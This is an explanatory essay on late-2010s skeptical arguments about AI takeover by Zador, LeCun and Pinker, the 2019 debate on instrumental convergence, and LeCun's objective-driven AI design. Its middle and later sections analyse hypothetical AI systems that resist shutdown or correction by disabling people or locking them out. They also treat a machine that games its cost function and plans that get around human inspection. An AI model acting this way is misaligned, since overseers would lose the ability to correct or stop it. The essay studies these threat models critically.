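# Zador, Pinker and LeCun on whether AI would seek to dominate

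## Skeptical arguments about AI takeover in the late 2010s

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The takeover is accidental if nobody designed the systems to do it. In the late 2010s, as warnings about this possibility reached a wide public, several scientists, including Anthony Zador, Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, replied that the people giving them confused being intelligent with wanting power. Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who studies hearing in rodents and maps the wiring of brains. LeCun, a computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook in 2019. Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard and the author of popular books on language and human nature.

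Zador, Pinker and LeCun were answering warnings that had famous backers. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, collected several in a March 2017 column for Scientific American, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Elon Musk had tweeted in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes," and Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that it could end the human race. In the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI built to make paperclips uses up its raw materials and then turns to whatever atoms are within reach, including those in people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, added that people might have no time to react, because a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

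In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker separates two worries about AI. In the older one, from science fiction, computers set out to dominate. In the newer one, illustrated by Bostrom's machine, an AI that neither hates anyone nor craves power causes harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal that people gave it. Zador and LeCun write of an "accidental AI takeover" but take their examples from the older tradition: HAL, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that attacks its crew to preserve itself, and Skynet, the defense network in *The Terminator*.

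### The basic terms

All three writers define intelligence narrowly. Pinker defines it as the ability to find new means to a goal, while Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On either definition, a driver who works out a way around a closed road is using intelligence. Her wish to get to work is separate, and no amount of skill at navigation would produce it.

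A *drive* is a built-in motive that an agent has whatever task it is doing, as a surgeon gets hungry during a long operation. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as an amateur plays the piano because she enjoys it. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps reach another goal, as people run for a bus to get somewhere. A machine might seek power because it has a drive to do so, or as a means to some other end. If an argument rules out the drive, the machine could still seek power as a means. Critics of the skeptics based their main reply on this second possibility, under the name of instrumental convergence.

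The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant chemist, for example, may spend a career on medicines or on poisons. Bostrom named the thesis and used it to warn that a very capable machine need not have humane goals. Pinker holds a very similar view ("Being smart is not the same as wanting something") but finds it reassuring, because a very capable machine need not have tyrannical goals either. The two camps therefore largely agree about how intelligence relates to goals, but disagree about which goals a real machine would end up with and what it would do to reach them.

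### Four kinds of argument

One group of skeptics argued that human-level AI was so far off that it was pointless to worry about it yet. The best-known line came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who told a San Francisco conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. Speaking at Stanford a year later, he said he saw no clear path to a sentient machine and thought one might take hundreds or thousands of years (Lynch 2017).

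Others trusted safeguards, arguing that engineers would make AI safer as they developed it, as they always had with dangerous machines. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer taking over and turn it off. Shermer also cites work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on an off switch called the "big red button."

Pinker, Zador and LeCun argued that a machine would have no reason to take over. Pinker argued that takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Zador and LeCun argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

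Finally, some skeptics complained that fear of takeover distracts from nearer harms. Ng told his Stanford audience that talk of evil AI was whitewashing a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. Zador and LeCun list weapons, economic disruption, widening inequality and failures in systems that lives depend on, and they cite an estimate that AI may in the long run displace 47 percent of American jobs. This complaint is a weak reason to doubt that AI would take over. A danger is a distraction only if it is improbable or remote, so anyone making the complaint first needs a separate argument that takeover is one or the other.

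Shermer makes a point relevant to all of these arguments by quoting the roboticist Alan Winfield, who described the doomsday story as a series of conditions: people build human-equivalent AI, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. All five must hold, so the story's probability is the product of each condition's probability given the ones before it. That product is about 3 percent if each condition has a 50 percent chance, and 59 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Multiplying the probabilities therefore can't show whether the story is likely without arguments for the individual numbers, which depend on timing, safeguards and motive.

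### Who argued what

Pinker's essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) is the earliest of the main texts. He wrote it for Edge, a website that asked a large group of scientists and writers one question a year. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. In a few paragraphs, he makes arguments about timing, safeguards and motive, and touches on distraction by saying that there are more pressing things to worry about.

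Zador and LeCun's article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, appeared on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. The only safeguard it mentions is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human, and it makes no argument based on how soon advanced AI might arrive.

| Text | Far off | Safeguards | No motive | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker, Edge essay, 2015 | yes | yes | yes | in passing |
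| Ng, in Higginbotham (2016) and Lynch (2017) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shermer, column, March 2017 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pinker, book chapter, 2019 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Zador and LeCun, September 2019 | no | in passing | yes | yes |

Zador, a leading neuroscientist, and LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote the 2019 article together. LeCun described it on Twitter as an opinion piece "by Tony Zador and me," in a post that PennNETS (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account, shared the next day. The article alone should therefore count as one source, since it does not show that the two reached the same conclusion independently from their different fields. An early sentence begins "To a neuroscientist," which suggests that the biology draws on Zador's expertise.

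The rest of the literature also contains fewer independent arguments than the number of publications implies. Shermer's argument about motive is a quotation from Pinker's Edge essay, and one of Shermer's lines on timing comes from Ng. Pinker repeats his complaint about a "muzzy" conception of intelligence in almost the same words in the 2019 chapter and in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Zador and LeCun do not cite Pinker, but they share his definition of intelligence, his appeal to natural selection and even his mention of testosterone.

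### Food processors and table saws

In the Edge essay, Pinker finds it bizarre to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards against harm as they proceed. He writes that they would need no special "rules of robotics" for this, only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and automobiles. A typical food processor, for example, will not spin its blade until the lid locks, and a table saw has a guard over the blade.

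In his 2019 chapter, Pinker gives the history behind the comparison. Governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and design changes, and deaths in industry, in the home and in transport fell by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. This achievement is evidence against assuming that engineers will be careless. But it depended on learning from accidents that left plenty of people alive to make the corrections, whereas those who fear an AI takeover are worried about a first failure that nobody could correct.

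Pinker writes that the worry about a machine overriding human safety assumes that AI will arrive "faster than we can design fail-safe precautions," whereas progress is slow and humans will be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage." Shermer also argues that slow development allows time to build in checks, so both arguments for safeguards rely partly on their view of timing.

The comparison with kitchen appliances also depends on the argument about motive. A sufficiently capable machine could perhaps work around its safeguards, which a table saw cannot do. Pinker recognizes this difficulty and asks whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards. He replies with another question, "Why would it want to?"

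### How the timing argument has fared

In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow." He added that experts had comically dismissed technologies that soon arrived and heralded others that never did, such as nuclear-powered cars. His description can now be compared with measurements of AI progress.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long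 the model works. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of these models are large language models, which developers train to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then train further to be useful. GPT-2, released in February 2019, seven months before Zador and LeCun's article, had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached a few minutes in 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, covered 11 models released since 2019, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling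 time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rounder figure, about a working week. The horizon grew nearly 50,000-fold in under eight years, though the tasks used to measure it changed during that time.

The 2025 paper extrapolated the long-run trend to forecast that AI would be able to finish a month-long software task (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 167 in a little over nine months, around September 2027.

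There is dispute over how far these figures apply beyond tidy software tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with the companies' data on their own work. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. METR itself also found weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, and models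 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, though, newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar."

These results contradict some of what Pinker wrote, but not all of it. In the 2019 chapter he described AI as confined to problems with huge training sets, an immediate and precise measure of success, and no need for "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning." The claim about reasoning is no longer true, because a program that debugs a complex system for the equivalent of several working days is reasoning in steps. The claim about measuring success is still partly true, since models remain strongest where a computer can check the answer. But "slow" was wrong even if Naam's objection is right, because a horizon 33 times shorter would still be far beyond anything available in 2015 or 2019. Pinker also joked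 that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away." Counted from 2015, that means 2030 to 2040, which now seems like a serious estimate.

Ng's longest estimate is harder to score, because it concerned sentience. METR does not measure sentience, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would not need any.

The argument about motive does not depend on when superhuman machines arrive, because its premises concern where goals come from. Pinker separated the two questions himself in 2019: "Even if we did invent superhumanly intelligent robots," he asked, why would they want to enslave their masters? Zador and LeCun go further and imagine a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, which they expect to stay under human command. If AI progress had stayed slow, people who were wrong about machine motives could have found out gradually, on weak systems, and changed course. With capabilities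 doubling every few months, there is less room for that, and more depends on whether the claim about motive is correct.

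## Zador and Pinker on dominance as an evolved trait

Zador and LeCun make their case in a few paragraphs of their Scientific American article. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal, but not the goal itself.
2. Animals got their basic goals, survival and reproduction, from natural selection, which also gave some of them a drive to dominate.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
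4. AI systems therefore have no survival instinct and no drive to dominate, unless people give them one.
5. An accidental AI takeover is therefore unlikely.

To support the first step, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly. These traits help animals survive, but none produces a wish to rule. A rabbit with horns would still run away, because it would lack a ram's motive to charge its rivals. Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with dominance because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and so to having offspring.

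The fourth step depends on their claim that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled." Animals are intelligent because intelligence helped their ancestors survive, so any intelligent animal also has survival instincts. Engineers build intelligence into machines for other purposes, and it can "serve whatever goals we set for it." A chess program plays to win but does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off mid-game.

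The history of AI shows that machines did not become intelligent by surviving, but it does not support the stronger claim that staying in operation makes no difference to a machine's goals. A survival instinct may also have sources other than natural selection. Later critics suggested that AI systems could learn human-like motives from text, or that a kind of selection could act on the systems themselves.

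The second step has another problem. According to the article's subtitle, a survival instinct "leads to the impulse to dominate others." But every animal has a survival instinct, and female orangutans, according to the article, do not seek dominance. Something else must explain why some animals do. For male elephants, the article's explanation is competition for mates.

### Pinker's version

In his 2015 Edge essay, Pinker grants that history includes the occasional despot or serial killer, but he attributes them to natural selection "shaping testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate." He finds it telling that many forecasters never consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines," able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilization.

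In the 2018 version, which Popular Science adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that natural selection is a competitive process, so in human brains reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He says a designed system could have quite different goals. His example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. He mentions neither testosterone nor female lines in this version. In the 2019 chapter, he repeats the point about bundling but leaves out the shmoos.

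The bundling argument is stronger than the one about testosterone because it explains why we can't infer from human history, as people are tempted to, that a more intelligent machine would dominate us. Humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others. But all of these examples involve one species with the same inherited motives, so they can't show what intelligence would do without those motives, whether good or bad.

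### The charge of projection

Pinker writes that takeover stories project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He claims both that machines would lack the motive to take over and that people who worry about a takeover are reading human motives into machines.

Even if the worriers are projecting, that doesn't refute their fear unless machines do lack the motive to dominate. A habitual liar who suspects his accountant of lying may well be projecting, but the accountant may still be lying, and the only way to find out is to check the books. If machines lack the motive, projection helps explain why so many clever people were wrong, but otherwise the worriers were right for a bad reason.

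Pinker also gives no evidence about the worriers, such as a comparison of their ambitions with those of the skeptics. His charge doesn't fit all of them, either. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no interest in status, so someone who fears it is not imagining an alpha male.

### How the two versions differ

Zador and LeCun begin with a survival instinct, which both sexes have in every species, whereas Pinker's 2015 essay starts from status-seeking in the males of one species.

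| | Zador and LeCun, 2019 | Pinker, 2015 | Pinker, 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolved | a survival instinct, leading to a drive to dominate | male status-seeking | ambition bundled with reasoning |
| Evidence offered | elephants, orangutans, testosterone, human power-seekers | despots and serial killers | the competitive nature of natural selection |
| Reliance on sex differences | in the animal examples only | heavy | none |

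If females turned out to be as domineering as males, Zador and LeCun would lose some illustrations but keep all five steps of their argument. Pinker would lose his example of an intelligence without the urge to dominate, but the later versions of his argument would be unaffected.

### Elephants and apes

Zador and LeCun write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs. The best support for this is *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016). In 1,923 hours of observation at a national park in Sri Lanka, the researchers recorded only 75 dominance interactions among 74 females, such as one elephant pushing another or displacing her from food. In a strict ranking, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The wins among these females fitted that pattern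 no better than chance (P = 0.64). Age mattered a little. The older elephant won 56 percent of the interactions and the younger 19 percent, and the rest were between elephants of the same age class.

An outside researcher, Chelliah, told Mongabay (2016) that elephants might settle rank through chemical signals, subtle postures or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely, because they counted every visible sign of submission as well as aggression and still found very few.

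Another result in the same paper fits the article less well. Female African savannah elephants in Kenya had a clear hierarchy, based on 264 interactions among 66 animals in 1,161 hours, while the females in Sri Lanka did not. The difference remained when the researchers cut the Kenyan data to 75 interactions. They attribute the difference to the environment. The Sri Lankan park gets about four times as much rain and has no predators that seriously threaten elephants, so females who don't get along can split up. Both groups were female, so a difference between the sexes can't explain why only one had a clear hierarchy.

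Female Asian elephants also compete much more in some places than in others. In *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, Gautam and Vidya (2023) studied a grassland beside a reservoir in southern India, where elephants crowded in to eat grass that was at least three times as abundant as in nearby forests. Females had about 1.15 hostile or submissive interactions an hour with members of their own clan, similar to the rate among female primates. Such interactions were about twice as frequent between females of different clans, and 84 of 92 encounters between clans involved some hostility or submission. Hierarchy within the clans was still weak. The article's picture of cooperative females is therefore roughly right within a clan, but not between clans competing for the same grass.

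According to the article, males "frequently fight for dominance." In *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*, LaDue, Vandercone and colleagues (2022) report very little fighting among 52 wild males, which they watched in 136 sessions averaging about 12 minutes each. Aggression made up 0.6 percent of social behavior, or about one event in ten hours, while friendly behavior made up 72.5 percent. Such short sessions could easily miss rare fights, and the researchers warn that they may have missed subtle signals of rank.

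Males can have a hierarchy even if they rarely fight, since animals that already know their rank have less reason to fight. Male elephants periodically enter musth, a sexually active state in which testosterone and related hormones rise. According to *Endocrine Correlates of Musth in Free-Ranging Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*, musth may be the most important determinant of dominance among male Asian elephants. This is the best evidence for the article's claim about testosterone, though it concerns only one sex of one species.

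The article says that male orangutans fight "occasionally," which is probably too mild. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at one site, 81 percent of males followed for at least five days had wounds inflicted by other orangutans. Adult males were the only recorded source of injury there. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* found that aggression was rare in captivity but that females did attack one another, mostly for no reason observers could see. This doesn't show that the females were seeking dominance, and captivity forces orangutans to live together when they mostly live alone in the wild.

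Female gorillas are a clearer counterexample to the idea that dominance is a male trait. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* describes highly stable rankings among them, with most aggression going from higher-ranking to lower-ranking females.

These studies support the first step of the argument. Females of two similar elephant species differ in how hierarchical they are, as do males and females of one species, with no obvious difference in intelligence to explain it. Dominance is much less closely tied to sex than Zador and LeCun or Pinker suggest, because females also compete and form rankings when conditions favor it. Since all of these animals evolved, they can't show what an intelligence that did not evolve would want.

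### Testosterone and leadership in humans

Zador and LeCun conclude from their animal examples that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence." In humans the correlation with testosterone seems to be small. In *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (2020), Geniole, Bird and colleagues combined 116 estimates covering 15,198 people and found a correlation of 0.054 between people's usual testosterone levels and aggression, which means testosterone accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in aggression. The correlation was 0.071 in men and practically zero in women. In experiments that gave people testosterone, the effect was 0.046 and not statistically significant.

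Aggression is an imperfect stand-in for dominance, since a person can seek status without wanting to hurt anyone. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, came closer to measuring ambition. They randomly gave 1,000 men a dose of testosterone or a placebo, then let them choose between earning a fixed rate for each piece of work and competing in a tournament. Testosterone raised the share choosing the tournament by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.1 to 7.9, so the true effect could well be zero. They also found no detectable effect on the eight other outcomes, which included risk-taking and generosity.

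Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether testosterone increases men's preference for status goods. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018), in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, reported that it does, but *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D)* reported no discernible effect in 64 men. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) suggest that testosterone promotes whatever behavior gains or keeps status in a given situation, which could reconcile such results. Testosterone could then make people generous in one setting and aggressive in another, and an average over many settings would hide its effect.

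These findings count more against Zador and LeCun than against Pinker. Zador and LeCun claim that ambition is more strongly correlated with testosterone than with intelligence. If the correlation with testosterone is close to zero, even a weak link between intelligence and ambition would reverse that ranking. Pinker's claim is about brain circuits that natural selection shaped. Testosterone might affect those circuits during development, which an experiment that gives adults a single dose can't test.

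Zador and LeCun add that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us." They cite no study, and even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence that intelligence and ambition are unrelated. If one person in a group of 100 seeks power, and intelligence has nothing to do with who it is, that person will be the smartest in the group only one time in a hundred. Power-seekers could also be well above average in intelligence and still rarely be the smartest. To show that the two are unrelated, Zador and LeCun would need to compare people who seek power with people who don't.

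### From "no evolved drive" to "no takeover"

Better data on elephants or hormones would do little to settle the disagreement about AI, because people who fear a takeover already accept the argument's first step. They know it as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Most of them can also accept that machines lack an evolved urge to dominate.

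The last step, from the absence of a drive to dominate to the absence of a takeover, needs the most support. It follows only if a machine would never seek control as a means to some other goal. The comparison with horns fails here because an intelligent machine, unlike horns, could work out that more control would help it achieve its goals.

In his 2019 chapter, Pinker treats this as a separate worry. In one of his examples, an AI whose job is to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do it. The example doesn't give the machine a wish to dominate, so denying that AI would have one doesn't answer the worry. Pinker replies that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not give it control of the universe without testing it. He adds that a machine clever enough to do such damage would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Both replies are about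 engineering and competence and don't depend on where motives come from. Zador and LeCun make no comparable reply in their article, and they don't consider whether a machine might protect itself simply to finish its task.

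## Whether safe objectives can be designed: the 2019 exchange and LeCun's proposal

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Elliot Olds commented that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down because that would interfere with making money. This is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

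Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, responded to the point, and LeCun and Zador answered him. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, tried to work out where they disagreed. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the conversation.

### The coffee robot

Russell illustrated the objection with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses the actions that earn it the most reward on average. His robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, even if the chance is small, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best strategy includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct.

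Suppose, for illustration, that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99, because the robot delivers the coffee 99 times in 100. Disabling the person first is worth 1, because the robot then always delivers. The gain is only 0.01, but nothing in the robot's objective counts against disabling the person, so the robot would do it.

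The example shows that a machine can have a reason to attack people without any drive to dominate them. It doesn't show that real robots would attack, because Russell chose the conditions. The button never fails, pressing it carries no penalty, and the robot's only goal is to get coffee. LeCun and Zador disputed these conditions in their replies.

### Safeguards and corrections

LeCun first noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This applies only to tasks that end, and Olds's stock trader would never finish. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes, much as Pinker had compared AI to food processors and table saws.

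In the coffee example, a safeguard term could be a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the person. Disabling the person is then worth 0.90 to the robot and leaving them alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves them alone. But if the chance of the person switching it off rises from 1 to 20 percent, leaving them alone is worth only 0.80, and the robot again does better to disable them. The penalty works only while it is larger than the chance of a shutdown.

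A designer could fix this by raising the penalty to 1, the full value of the coffee. It is harder to prevent an equivalent action that nobody thought to penalize, such as locking the person out of the kitchen, which is still worth 1.00. Richard Mallah, another commenter, argued that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

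LeCun agreed that designers can't foresee everything, so he wanted a way to add new terms to the objective when bad behavior appears. He argued that societies already do this with education and laws, and that it should be easier with machines because engineers can change the firmware. In the example, someone would notice the locked door and add a penalty for it.

This works if the robot lets people make the correction. But a correction that stops the deliveries is as bad for the robot's current objective as a shutdown. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone will rewrite the objective in this way, then under the current objective, leaving people able to do so is worth 0.95 and preventing them is worth 1.00. So people's ability to correct the robot also needs protection.

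LeCun cited Facebook as an example of a correction. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable because people had noticed the side effects and acted. Both were right about the case, which shows that competent companies do deploy bad objectives and can correct them when the system does nothing to stop them.

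### Retaliation and rare solutions

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best strategy, since they might retaliate or build "protector robots." If an attack carries a 30 percent risk that someone stops the robot, its expected value is 0.70, compared with 0.99 for leaving people alone. LeCun argued that a machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.

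In the example, retaliation deters the robot only if the risk of being stopped is greater than the risk of being switched off. If a more capable robot cut the risk of being stopped to 0.5 percent, attacking would be worth 0.995 and again be the better choice. Deterrence therefore weakens as machines get better at avoiding retaliation, which is the situation that worries people most.

Defensive machines also need safe objectives. Russell joked that the National Rifle Association would approve of them, and Bengio took him to mean that armed robots might themselves be misaligned. LeCun replied that the machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. But engineers would have to build that limit into the machines' objectives, so the machines can't be a fallback if engineers don't know how to do that.

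Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing people, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "close to a set of measure 0," which means roughly that a scenario picked at random would almost never be one of them. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is valid but not natural.

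Zador may be right that extermination is rarely the best plan. But Russell replied that people also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A force field would keep people from switching the robot off, as a locked kitchen door would, but on a larger scale. The rarity of cases where extermination is the best plan is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an optimizing machine searches for the plan with the highest value, however unusual.

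LeCun also argued from biology that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in orangutans. The instrumental goal in the coffee example is weak, since staying on gains the robot only 0.01, but even a weak goal is enough to determine what the robot does if nothing opposes it. Orangutans are also a poor example, because the males often injure one another.

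### Where the exchange ended

Russell complained more broadly that AI researchers build machines to optimize a fixed objective that they assume is correct. He didn't think anyone could work out the right one in advance. He preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell answered with climate change, which many people regard as an existential or near-existential threat. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to cause it, but they pursued profit and proved hard to stop. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim if climate change is that dangerous.

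Bengio concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry. Zador accepted much of this summary and agreed that value alignment "is not a solved problem," though he still considered killer robots a distraction from more serious issues. This was a large concession, because the article's reassurance depends on AI lacking a drive to dominate, and the article offers no solution to value alignment.

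Alex Turner, a researcher who was then trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence, later criticized both sides. He thought they should have specified an environment and the objectives an AI might plausibly have, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy, or that a machine would learn to seek it. Russell had given one case in which disabling a person is optimal, and Zador had asserted that such cases are rare, but neither had a way to count them. Turner did think the article raised a good question: if people choose the objective, why must it reward seeking power?

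### Objective-driven AI

LeCun has since proposed a design for choosing objectives safely, which he calls *objective-driven AI*. He first set it out in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described how such a machine would decide what to do:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from its sensors and memory.
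2. It imagines a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs measure how dangerous each state along the way is.
5. A planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, which the machine then carries out.

For a plan with *n* steps, the total can be written as:

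cost of plan = C(sₙ) + w × [G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)]

Here s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, C is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost, and w sets how much the guardrails count. For example, if a robot is crossing a room, C could fall as the robot nears the door, and G could rise as it nears a person.

In this formula the guardrail is a weighted penalty, like the 0.1 for disabling the person, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. With a hard constraint, the planner instead rejects every plan whose predicted states break the rule and picks the best-scoring plan from the rest. A coffee robot with a hard constraint against disabling people would never choose to do so, even if it were certain that someone would switch it off.

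LeCun has described both versions. In the lecture, the planner minimizes the task and guardrail costs together, which suggests penalties. In 2025 he wrote that the machine could act only "subject to guardrails," which sounds more like a constraint. The difference matters because, as Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) note in *JEPA-Shield*, finite penalties do not guarantee that a robot will respect its limits. But neither version would stop the robot from locking the kitchen door if no guardrail covers doors, or from hitting someone if its world model wrongly predicts that it will miss.

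### Byrnes's objection

The design also depends on what engineers put into the guardrails. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on a version of this problem, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun has specified almost none of this content. LeCun's 2022 paper calls for a hardwired "intrinsic cost" but describes its social part in only a few phrases, such as making the machine feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans.

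Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could score video frames for whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the machine. Engineers could train a neural network on those scores, freeze it and install it as part of the cost. A machine with this cost might strap people into beds and keep them on heroin drips, since they would be nearby, apparently joyful and full of praise. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that a machine wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't insist on the exact scenario.

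The problem is that the planner searches for whatever the frozen network scores well, including situations it scores well by mistake. Bengio had made a similar point in the 2019 thread. When LeCun suggested that one powerful AI could set the objectives of another, Bengio replied that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that optimizing against a fixed judge does not work.

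LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the machine can't drift toward bad behavior. In 2019, however, he said that objectives must be updatable because nobody can predict all their effects. His design includes a "configurator" that can adjust the cost for different tasks, but he doesn't explain how people could fix a basic mistake in the hardwired part.

One commenter told Byrnes that the cost module would read the world model's internal variables instead of raw video, which might prevent some errors. Byrnes answered that people would then have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. A more general defense is that LeCun wrote a vision paper, which naturally leaves details open. Byrnes compares the paper to a plan to engineer a new intelligent species and work out later whether it will care about people.

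*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) gives the best reply to Byrnes, pointing out that the machine makes explicit plans. If people can read the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the machine carries it out. They wouldn't need a formula for everything that could go wrong, since anyone who saw the heroin plan would reject it. But the check fails if people can't interpret the world model, and the same post warns that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to get around the check. Inspection could make up for some missing guardrails, mainly when plans are simple enough for people to understand.

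### Submission and empathy as instincts

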